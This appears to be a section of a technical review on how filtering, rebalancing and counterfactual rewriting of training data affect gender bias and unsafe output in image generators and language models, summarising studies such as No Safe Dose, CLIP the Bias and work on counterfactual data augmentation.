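The people in pictures from an early version of DALL·E 3 were mostly white, young and female. That version also sometimes drew suggestive pictures that nobody had asked for, most noticeably of women. For example, a prompt describing a shocked woman called Sarah with her mouth open and her arms folded near her chest could produce one. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a strictly filtered DALL·E 3, so it's unclear whether the looser filters caused either result.

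The company dealt with the suggestive pictures after training. When a detector flags an image, the system regenerates it, steering away from whatever set off the detector. At launch, 0.7% of a set of prompts chosen to provoke such pictures still produced them.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI replaced a strict filter with a loose one within weeks. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, version 2.0 used a threshold of 0.1, which excluded from the training data any image with more than a 10% estimated chance of being unsafe.

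Users complained about the results. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the dataset, and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company announced version 2.1, with a less aggressive filter and better anatomy and hands.

The new threshold was 0.98, according to the list of versions in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The card's general description of the training data still gives 0.1, apparently left over from version 2.0. At 0.98, the filter removes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI continued training the base version of 2.0 for another 220,000 steps on the more loosely filtered data, so the final model learned from pictures that the strict filter would have excluded. Version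 2.1 is the one in which Ghosh and Caliskan found heavily sexualised pictures of Latin American women.

This history is suggestive but isn't a controlled test of filtering. Between versions 1 and 2, Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, which changes how the generator interprets every prompt and could explain some of the complaints about version 2.0's images of people. Version 2.1 kept the new encoder but had more training than 2.0, which could have improved hands and faces regardless of the filter.

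Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL using 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images. The average share of images that a safety checker flagged fell from 20.9% to 14.4% and then to 11.3%. But gender bias in pictures of occupations increased. Across ten occupations, with 50 pictures each, the more common gender made up an average of 92% of the people in version 1.5, 96% in version 2.1 and 99% in XL. In XL, the pictures for eight of the ten occupations showed only one gender.

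A filter that removes images of women could contribute to that pattern, though it doesn't explain why nurses and flight attendants were all women in every version. The models also differ in much more than their filters, and Stability AI didn't disclose how it filtered the data for XL.

The team also found that version 2.1 still drew naked women for some prompts that mentioned art, such as one that named an artist known for erotic comics but also included the words "with clothes". Removing the most obviously sexual photographs evidently didn't remove the association between certain artists and naked women.

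### Whom filters remove

Even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women than of men if the web has more sexual pictures of women. A biased classifier adds to the imbalance by removing more of the harmless pictures of women. Reweighting can restore the balance in either case, but only a better classifier will bring back the variety lost with the harmless pictures. To see which problem is larger, a developer can have people check a sample of the deleted pictures and compare the share of mistakes for women and for men.

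Some categories contain both harmless and abusive pictures. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) used an automatic detector to score the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a widely used dataset of labelled photographs, for sexual content. The highest-scoring classes were mostly those in which young women predominated. The bikini class averaged 0.859 out of 1 and included 24 confirmed voyeuristic photographs taken on beaches. A threshold strict enough to remove those would also remove many ordinary swimwear pictures, while a loose one would keep both.

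Labels that come with a dataset may not be good enough to filter by. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. LAION-400M's publishers estimated that less than 1% of it was unsafe for work, but searches for words such as "Latina", "Desi" and "nun" repeatedly returned sexual images, and its safety labels proved unreliable.

Filters unrelated to sexual content can also change who appears in the data. Hong and colleagues studied one that keeps an image only if CLIP scores it as a close match for its caption. They applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets, and kept the best-matching 30%. They then used software to label the gender of about 11,000 people who each appeared alone in an image.

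Before filtering, the dataset had 42.1% more pictures of men than of women. Afterwards it had 63.9% more, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Pictures of girls and women under 20 were more likely to pass the filter than pictures of boys and men of the same age, but pictures of older women were less likely to pass than those of older men. Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words.

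These are correlations, and the websites that carry pictures of men may have better captions. Whatever the cause, a generator trained on the filtered data gets the same skewed mix. LAION's developers used this kind of filter too, so the imbalance may have been in Stable Diffusion's data before Stability AI removed any sexual images.

Text filters can also flag sentences about some groups more often than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on English sentences from the web. One was a blocklist of sexual words that developers used to clean C4, a large text dataset. It flags any text that contains a listed word, whatever the context. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 76.8% and 48.5%.

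Those percentages are high because the team calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show how unevenly the blocklist flags sentences about different groups within that set, but not what share of all writing about women it would remove. A blocklist of slurs showed the opposite pattern for transgender people, flagging 3.5% of the sentences about them and 5.7% of those about cisgender people.

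Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. That figure doesn't apply to filtered text in general, because the team chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. By the students' judgement, the filters made errors in both directions. All four filters passed a sentence promoting sexual webcam shows, though the students marked it for removal, and one flagged a medical description of how doctors examine warts.

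### A controlled test

OpenAI compared two GLIDE models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator several times, varying the share of unsafe pictures in the data. They kept the text encoder, the settings and the number of training steps the same.

The team started with 7.94 million AI-generated pictures. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images for safety, labelled 1.2% of them unsafe in nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. The researchers made a clean dataset by deleting the unsafe pictures and two dirtier ones by duplicating them. They tested the models trained on these datasets with 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless ones. The table shows two quality scores and the share of generated pictures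 that LlavaGuard labelled unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training data | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 28.1 | 0.261 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 27.9 | 0.260 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 28.0 | 0.261 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 27.7 | 0.260 |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures, but only when the prompts were designed to produce them. Nearly all of the increase had occurred by the time 5% of the training data was unsafe. FID and CLIPScore hardly changed, so filtering did not measurably reduce image quality in this experiment. However, the filter removed only about one picture in 80, and these scores might not detect the kind of damage to human figures that Stable Diffusion's users complained about.

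When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe, compared with 16.6% for the model trained on clean data. The unsafe training pictures therefore account for a difference of about four points. Friedrich and colleagues compare 20.6% with 1.2% and describe the result as a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because nine tenths of the prompts were attempts to get unsafe pictures.

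The result holds up well in repeated runs. Across five training seeds and five sets of starting noise, the rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the clean model and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the 1.2% model. The published table of these runs has the same numbers in the first row and first column for each model, which looks like a copying error. But a separate replication with a second training seed reproduced the main rates to within 0.4 percentage points. Three other safety classifiers gave different counts of unsafe pictures, but their counts also rose as the unsafe share of the data increased from 0% to 5%.

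The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. With 96,000 unsafe pictures in the full dataset, 20.6% of the trained model's output was unsafe. With the same 96,000 in a dataset of one million, the rate was 26.2%. When the full dataset was cut to one million pictures but the unsafe proportion stayed at 1.2%, the rate was 21.5%, which is not significantly different from 20.6%.

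A higher proportion of unsafe pictures also means that the model is trained on them more often. To separate the two effects, the team trained another model with 0.6% unsafe data for twice as long. The rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. That test used only one training seed, but it suggests that a developer with more data needs to remove the same fraction of it, and that longer training won't undo the benefit of filtering.

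Some kinds of unsafe training pictures affected the output much more than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures but had little influence. Nudity was one of the categories to which the output was most sensitive. It appeared in 2.7% of all pictures generated by the clean model, compared with 4.5% at the original level of contamination and 5.1% at the highest. Filtering out naked people therefore reduces nudity in the output, though more than half of it remained when the original dataset was filtered.

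### Why unsafe pictures remain

The clean model's 16.6% needs explaining, since LlavaGuard had found nothing unsafe in its training data. Friedrich and colleagues tested several possible causes.

- **Unsafe pictures that the filter missed.** The team removed every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, which cost another 14.7% of the data. The rate fell only to 13.6%.
- **The use of AI-generated training pictures.** A model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web did worse, at 23.1%.
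- **The text encoder.** Replacing it with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP whose developers had trained it to suppress unsafe concepts, lowered the rate to 9.6%. Standard CLIP gave 14.7%.
- **The size of the model.** A version with three times as many parameters gave 16.3%.

The team also calculated a direction in the original encoder's output that distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, and removed it while generating pictures. This didn't lower the rate, which was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error.

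Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. A model that has learned what people, skin and beds look like may be able to draw a sexual scene without training on sexual photographs. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it by ruling out others and did not observe it directly. The SafeCLIP result also shows that the encoder contributes, even if no single direction accounts for its effect. The measured rate of remaining unsafe output also varies by classifier, with the four classifiers giving rates from 9.2% to 19.3% for the same clean model.

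Further training also reduced the benefit of filtering. The team fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe. The clean model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, which was higher than the unfiltered model's 20.6% before fine-tuning. The models with unsafe training data got worse too, so the clean one stayed ahead, but its lead over the 9.6% model narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9.

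Fine-tuning for better-looking pictures may have made the models better at drawing everything, including what the adversarial prompts were meant to produce. The original schedule repeated the small dataset more than a thousand times, and the pictures broke down when the team reran it on the SafeCLIP model with different hardware. But damaged pictures are unlikely to be the main reason for the increase, because a much shorter schedule of 1,000 steps raised the clean model's rate by the same 8.7 points. A developer who buys or downloads a filtered model should therefore test it again after any fine-tuning, even fine-tuning unrelated to sexual content.

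*No Safe Dose* measures unsafe content but doesn't compare how the models depict women and men. Filtering could halve the number of sexualised pictures of each and still leave women sexualised ten times as often as men. The 1% rate for harmless prompts doesn't rule out sexualised depiction either, because automatic detectors can miss it. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison by measuring how often a detector of sexual content flags pictures of people of different genders and races. Friedrich and colleagues have released their models and pictures to researchers, so somebody could do the same for each level of filtering.

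### The case for keeping some toxic data

OpenAI filtered strictly because it expected that making a model forget what it had learned would be hard. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. Earlier research had found that later training tends to bypass a language model's ability to produce toxic text rather than remove it. They argue that if the ability will remain anyway, the model should learn the concept of toxicity clearly enough for developers to find and suppress it.

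Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. It often represents a concept as a direction in its internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text. A network has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ with the others as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value near 0 means that developers can change the concept without disturbing others. A value near 1 means that suppressing it will also change something unrelated. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap for a rare pattern fell as the team added more examples of it. Filtering out nearly all toxic text might therefore leave a language model with a blurred concept of toxicity that is hard to suppress cleanly.

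The team tested this on Olmo-1B, a small language model. They trained several versions, each on the same amount of text from C4 plus a different amount from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One of them, steering, shifts some of the activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text, without changing the weights.

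The table compares the clean model with the one whose data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is an automatic score from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
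| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. After every correction in the table it was less toxic, although ordinary fine-tuning made little difference. The strongest evidence comes from weak steering, which cut toxicity on ToxiGen to less than half the clean model's score with almost the same loss. Strong steering is a less fair comparison because it damaged the 4chan model's general predictions more. When the share of 4chan text went above 10%, steering became less effective again.

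This is limited evidence about bias because the score measures rude and hateful language, and a model can express a stereotype politely. Olmo-1B is also very small, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to experiment to find the best proportion for their own models.

The argument might carry over to images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* describes a method that steers an image generator away from inappropriate content using what the generator has learned about such content. A generator trained without sexual images might have a weaker concept of them to steer away from.

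In *No Safe Dose*, models trained on more unsafe data remained less safe after fine-tuning. This neither confirms nor refutes Li and colleagues' claim about keeping such data, because the models were fine-tuned for beauty and the claim concerns training or steering that targets the unwanted behaviour. A proper test would apply the same safety steering to the clean and contaminated generators and compare sexualised depiction of women and men separately, at equal image quality.

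Even a positive result would justify keeping only some kinds of material. Abuse images would still be illegal, and people whose private photographs ended up on the web would still not have consented to their use. The result would also be of limited use for a generator with public weights, because anyone who runs the model can switch the steering off. Without steering, the contaminated model was the less safe one in both experiments.

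## Rebalancing and rewriting the training data

As an alternative to filtering, a developer can keep most of the data and change its proportions, so that women and men appear equally often with each job. With pictures, the developer uses some examples more often than others. With text, a program can write the missing examples by replacing "he" with "she".

Both methods assume that a model's bias comes largely from the proportions in its training data.

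### How closely models follow their data

The annotation of LAION-400M described earlier supports this assumption. Girrbach and colleagues also compared women's share of the pictures for each of 2,261 words with the gender bias of CLIP models trained on the same dataset. A straight line explained 57–71% of the variation between words, depending on which photographs they used to test CLIP. The paper's summary figure of 60–70% combines this result with the figure of about 64% for Stable Diffusion. Fitting a curve instead of a line added only one to three percentage points.

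This figure measures how well the data predict which words lean towards women and which towards men, not the share of bias that balanced data would remove. If a model doubled every gap in its training data, the line would fit perfectly even though the model would be twice as biased as the data.

Whether models exaggerate gaps in this way is a separate question. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied it in Stable Diffusion with 62 occupations. For each one, they compared the percentage of women in the generated pictures, $G$, with the percentage in training pictures whose captions named the job, $T$:

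$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive $A$ means that the generator is further from an even split than its training data. At first, $A$ averaged 12.57 percentage points. But about 60% of the captions contained explicit gender information, such as "female mechanic", while the test prompts contained none. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They mentioned it for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics.

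The team repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts:

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts and without gender words | 4.35 |

When the team used the original random captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification because many of those captions specify the person's gender. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. The calculation also leaves out occupations whose bias changed direction between the data and the output. Even so, most of the apparent amplification came from differences between the training captions and the prompts, and the generator mostly reproduced the proportions it had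 learned.

Rebalancing can therefore work, but a developer has to balance the pictures whose captions resemble users' prompts. In the training data for "engineer", women appeared in 25% of the pictures overall, in 40% of those with a gender word in the caption, and in 10% of those without one. Suppose there are 1,000 such pictures, half with a gender word and half without. The developer could add 500 copies of pictures captioned "female engineer", and the dataset would then show 750 women and 750 men. But 90% of the pictures captioned only "engineer" would still show men, and those captions are the most similar to what a user types. The developer would have to balance those pictures separately, or delete the gender words from some of the other captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts.

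### Balancing pictures by group and job

To balance a dataset, a developer first labels each example with a group and with whatever the group should not predict, such as a job. The next step is to count every combination and give each one a weight. For group $g$ and job $y$, with a target share $\pi_g$ for the group, the weight is

$$w(g,y) = \frac{\pi_g N_y}{N_{g,y}}$$

$N_y$ is the number of pictures of the job, and $N_{g,y}$ is the number of those that show the group doing it. The table shows an example with an invented dataset of 1,000 pictures and a target of 50% women.

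| Job | Men | Women | Weight, men | Weight, women | Weighted men | Weighted women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 320 | 80 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 200 | 200 |
| Nurse | 30 | 170 | 3.33 | 0.59 | 100 | 100 |
| Other | 250 | 150 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | | | 500 | 500 |

Balancing only the totals would not be enough. Weighting every man by 0.83 and every woman by 1.25 would produce 500 of each, but 267 of the men and 100 of the women would be engineers. These are the same shares as before, 53% of the men and 20% of the women, so the weights would remove the representation bias but leave the association bias unchanged.

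The developer can apply the weights during training, as OpenAI did to correct for its sexual-content filter, or resample the data. Resampling by deletion alone would keep 80 engineers, 30 nurses and 150 others of each gender, or 520 of the 1,000 pictures. Weighting keeps every picture, but each of the 30 male nurses counts more than three times, and the model still learns what male nurses look like from very few examples. Neither option changes how the pictures depict people, so depiction bias can remain.

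### M4 and the CLIP experiments

The largest test of this approach is *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The Google DeepMind team trained more than 150 CLIP models on ordinary and balanced versions of WebLI, a collection of pictures and captions from the web. Most runs used a billion image-text pairs each.

To balance the data, they developed an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. It gives each example a number $q$ between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the example shows group $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_r$ be 1 if it has label $r$, such as "engineer". M4 looks for values of $q$ that meet two conditions:

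$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

The first condition limits representation bias by requiring the group's share of the kept examples to be close to the target $\pi_k$. The second limits association bias by requiring the same among the kept examples with each label. For female engineers in the table above, the second condition is $80\,q_w - 320\,q_m \approx 0$. Keeping all the female engineers and a quarter of the male engineers satisfies it.

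Many sets of values can meet these conditions, so M4 uses the values closest to one common rate, which changes the data as little as possible. If the conditions can't all hold at once, it allows some violations and adds a penalty for each. The algorithm processes one example at a time, which makes it practical for billions of pictures. In these experiments it kept 90% of the data, presumably because most web pictures don't show a person in one of the listed jobs.

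The labels came from an image classifier and a search for words in the caption. These two sources can disagree. For example, one picture had the caption "a male doctor wearing a green scrub", but the classifier labelled the person a woman. M4 therefore removes the correlation between gender and job for every combination of the two sources.

The team tested representation bias by showing each model 8,000 pictures from ImageNet and asking it to choose between "man" and "woman". An unbiased model should favour neither across a varied set of pictures. To test association bias, they measured how differently each model matched occupations to men and women in three datasets of people. Balancing reduced both biases. Training for longer on ordinary data did not reduce representation bias and made association bias worse.

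### When the model sees the balanced data

The researchers also tested whether it matters when a model sees balanced data. They split training into two stages and switched datasets between them. Some models saw balanced data for only the first or last 10% of training, some for the first or last 90%, and some throughout.

Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last in training. Using balanced data for just the final tenth of training substantially reduced it. Much of the bias returned when the final tenth was ordinary data instead, so adapting a balanced model on ordinary data risks undoing the balancing.

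Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, and the order of the data made little difference. A model that saw balanced data for 10% of its training got only a small part of the benefit, whether that 10% came first or last. This may be because associations with jobs consist of many separate links, while a general preference for "man" over "woman" is a single tendency that a little training can shift. The experiment did not test this explanation.

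Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works well against representation bias but less well against association bias, and they recommend balancing the data from the start. However, their fine-tuning used 100 million examples, the last tenth of a training run of one billion pairs, while someone who fine-tunes a finished model usually has a few thousand. They also used data balanced in a general way, so their result provides little evidence about training that targets a particular association directly.

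### Proxies

Removing the correlation between gender and "pilot" may not stop a model from associating pilots with men. A cockpit looks like other machinery, and if pictures of machinery mostly show men, machinery becomes a proxy for gender and the model can still connect cockpits with men.

The DeepMind team used a language model to list 42 objects that might link gender and occupation, including briefcases, helmets, sewing and toothbrushes. M4 then removed the correlation between gender and each object, and between gender and each occupation.

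This reduced representation bias further, especially in models that had larger internal representations and were trained on more data. The test for this bias uses pictures of all kinds, many of which show objects and no people. If the training data no longer connect tools with men, the model is less likely to associate a picture of a hammer with "man".

Adding proxies, such as briefcases, made association bias worse than balancing on occupations alone, probably because M4 could not meet all the extra conditions at once. If M4 cannot fully separate gender from both briefcases and managers, it may do both imperfectly, and the test measures only managers. The team's mathematical analysis also suggests that balancing some proxies but not others can strengthen the remaining indirect links, and no list of 42 objects is complete. A developer concerned mainly with occupational bias should therefore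 start without proxies and measure whether adding them helps.

### How much bias remained, and what happened to quality

In the main experiments, balancing improved image classification and worsened retrieval, the task of matching pictures to captions. Both effects were statistically clear. Balancing had removed about a quarter of the adults that an object detector found in the data, and the researchers traced both effects to this loss. Few ImageNet pictures are about people, so a model that saw more objects and fewer people did better on them. But about 40% of the pictures in COCO, a standard retrieval test, have captions that mention people. Deleting pictures of people at random, without balancing, produced the same pattern.

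An alternative is to keep the pictures and neutralise the captions, for example by changing "she" to "the person". In a small test, this largely avoided the effect on quality. The team left the method's effect on bias for later work.

A second experiment used SigLIP, a later variant of CLIP, with ten billion training examples and an extra filter that removed pictures with poorly matching captions. The balanced version included the proxies. To test association bias, the researchers gave the model pictures of a random man and a random woman and recorded which one it matched to a given job. The gap is the difference between how often it picked the man and the woman, and the table gives the largest gap for any occupation. The quality scores are percentages of correct answers.

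| Test | Ordinary data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet classification | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, finding the picture for a caption | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| Flickr, finding the caption for a picture | 98.5 | 98.8 |
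| Flickr, finding the picture for a caption | 94.3 | 94.9 |

On FairFace, a gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. Balancing narrowed the split to about 65% to 35%, but 77% of the gap remained even though the model had trained on balanced data throughout. Given the earlier result, a version without proxies might have done better, but the team did not report one.

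Quality rose slightly on every test. The SigLIP experiment changed the training method, the data filter and the amount of training at the same time, so it can't show which change removed the drop in retrieval performance.

A model can appear unbiased because it cannot tell women from men. The main experiments also tested for this, and the balanced models recognised gender about as well as the others did.

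*CLIP the Bias* did not test image generators. A less biased CLIP might help as a text encoder, but the denoising network would still learn from its own training images. Developers have since used similar methods in released models. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes openly available encoders trained with "de-biasing filters" and reports more balanced quality across culturally diverse data.

### Swapping words in text

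Text has an advantage over pictures, because a program can create the missing examples. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) gives an early definition of this method, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a list of word pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen.
2. Find every training sentence that contains a listed word.
3. Copy the sentence and replace each listed word with its partner.
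4. Train on the original sentences and the copies together.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. If "engineer" appears in 900 sentences with "he" and 100 with "she", the copies bring both numbers to 1,000. The other words in those sentences also become balanced between "he" and "she", including words nobody thought of as stereotyped. This is harder to achieve with images, where each label needs its own balancing condition. But CDA swaps only the words on its list. If names aren't on it, a sentence about "John" and "his" work may become one about "John" and "her" work, which leaves the link between engineers and male names in place.

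Simple replacement also produces bad sentences:

| Original | After a naive swap | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She lost her keys. | He lost him keys. | "Her" can mean "him" or "his" |
| Queen Elizabeth visited Canada. | King Elizabeth visited Canada. | The title belongs to a particular person |
| American women won the right to vote in 1920. | American men won the right to vote in 1920. | The new sentence is false |
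| Muslims fast during Ramadan. | Hindus fast during Ramadan. | The rest of the sentence fits only one group |

The 2018 paper deals with the first problem by checking each word's grammatical role, and with the second by leaving a gendered word unchanged when it refers to someone mentioned by name. False statements are harder to catch because they may be grammatical.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) measured how often the swaps go wrong in ordinary text, comparing a simple method with a more careful one on a 50-million-token mix of web pages, news and Wikipedia. The simple method finds sentences that mention the more common group and changes half of them, checking only the grammatical role of each word. The careful method first skips sentences that look historical or political. A language model then chooses most of the replacement words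 and checks the result for grammar and facts. The careful method stops when the groups are about equal.

The imbalance score in the table is the total $D$ defined earlier, with equal shares as the target. One human reviewer read 100 sentences for each method, and the last two columns show how often the reviewer agreed with the decision to change a sentence or leave it alone.

| Attribute | Imbalance, original | Imbalance, simple | Imbalance, careful | Correct, simple | Correct, careful |
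|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 6% | 46% |

For gender, the careful method was better in every respect. For age and religion, it rejected so many sentences that the imbalance hardly changed, while the simple method reduced the imbalance but introduced many errors. Gender is easier to swap because a pronoun is often incidental to the sentence. "The engineer said she would review the code" works just as well with "he". Writers usually mention a person's religion because the sentence is about religion, so swapping it changes a fact. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) therefore works reasonably well for gender in English but poorly for religion.

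### Pretraining on rewritten text

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes an early test of CDA in pretraining. The researchers trained BERT from scratch for a million steps on Wikipedia sentences and their swapped copies. They also tried a version that needed less compute, in which they continued training a public model on the swapped sentences alone. When later trained to rate how similar two sentences are, the debiased models picked up gendered correlations more slowly than the unmodified ones. CDA helped most on tests that used the same list of gendered words as the training data, so part of the measured improvement may not extend to other words.

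In 2022, Qian and colleagues replaced the word list with a language model that rewrote references to gender, ethnicity and age. They pretrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the rewritten text and called the new model FairBERTa. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that this reduced bias substantially and slightly improved general performance.

Few teams have repeated such experiments, because even a BERT-sized model takes more than 500 GPU-hours to pretrain. Trhlik and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs less compute among models from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. The model they chose takes just over 30 GPU-hours to pretrain.

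To check that the small model was a fair substitute for BERT, they applied several existing debiasing methods to both and compared the resulting changes in bias and language ability. The changes had a correlation of 0.98. That somewhat overstates the agreement, because the statistic is calculated from the combination of the two measures that matches best, and they compared only a handful of methods. Bias changed in the same direction in both models, which is stronger support.

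They then changed the pretraining text in several ways:

- **CDA for gender.** Adding swapped copies made the text 59% longer. The model learned some grammar more slowly but nearly caught up, and its bias stopped growing. Copying the same number of random sentences caused a similar loss of performance and only a small drop in bias, so the swaps themselves made most of the difference. Runs with four random seeds gave similar results.
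- **Rewriting references to gender and race.** This method, based on FairBERTa's, reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance.
- **Deleting toxic sentences.** This reduced bias clearly, at a small cost to performance. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences had the same cost but a smaller effect on bias.
- **Rewriting toxic sentences politely.** Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, did the rewriting. Bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences carried over some of Llama's own biases.

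The last result is a reason for caution about any method that uses one language model to clean the data of another.

The bias score here averages CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which have the faults described earlier. CrowS-Pairs is also an unusually easy test for CDA, because CDA trains the model on the same kind of sentence pairs. The small models write too poorly to test whether their stories are less stereotyped. Trhlik and colleagues recommend them only for finding methods worth trying on larger models.

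### Rewritten text and larger models

Görge and colleagues tested their rewritten text on larger models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They did not have the resources to pretrain these from scratch, so they trained low-rank adapters for existing pretrained models on the text. To prepare the text, they deleted sentences that expressed strong stereotypes and then made gender swaps.

Their most useful addition was a control in which they trained the same models on a similar amount of the original text. Many earlier studies compared a debiased model only with the model before any further training, so they couldn't separate the effect of the rewriting from the effect of training on more text.

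The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The ideal score is 50% on CrowS-Pairs and 0 on BBQ. BBQ is a set of questions about people, and the score here covers those that don't give enough information to answer. For the last three columns, the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a…" for ten jobs stereotyped as female and ten stereotyped as male. These columns show the female share of gendered words in the completions for each set of jobs, converted from the paper's imbalance scores, and the difference between the two shares.

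| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | "Female" jobs | "Male" jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.1% | 0.11 | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
| Ordinary text | 60.3% | 0.02 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Simple swaps | 63.1% | 0.06 | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| Careful swaps | 62.5% | 0.08 | 74% | 47% | 27 points |

On the two standard benchmarks, training on ordinary text did better than training on either kind of rewritten text. Without this control, researchers would have credited the swaps with an improvement that any further training might have produced. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell from 60.0% to 53.6% with ordinary text and to 54.0% and 54.6% with the rewritten versions, so the swaps did not cause the decline.

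The sentence completions do show an effect of the rewriting. The swaps changed male words to female ones but not the reverse, because male words were more common in the text. The model then used more female words for every job, which almost balanced the "male" jobs but made the "female" ones more lopsided. Görge and colleagues call this overcorrection. But the difference between the two sets of jobs, which measures association bias, fell more than with ordinary text. The same was true in the two smaller models, where the difference was 36 points in Llama 3.2 1B and 30 in Qwen3 0.6B with careful swaps, compared with 53 and 55 with ordinary text. Adding swapped copies in both directions might have reduced the association without tilting the model towards women, but the team did not try it.

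### Labels, overlapping groups and cost

Balancing requires a label for every person, and nobody can label hundreds of millions of people by hand. Girrbach and colleagues used three vision-language models to label a sample of LAION-400M, kept the pictures that all three labeled the same way, and trained a smaller classifier on those. The classifier's output matched existing gender labels 90–95% of the time on two other datasets, but when a person was mostly hidden, it sometimes relied on clothing. A dataset balanced with such labels is therefore partly balanced by clothing, and people who dress against the stereotype could be counted as the wrong gender.

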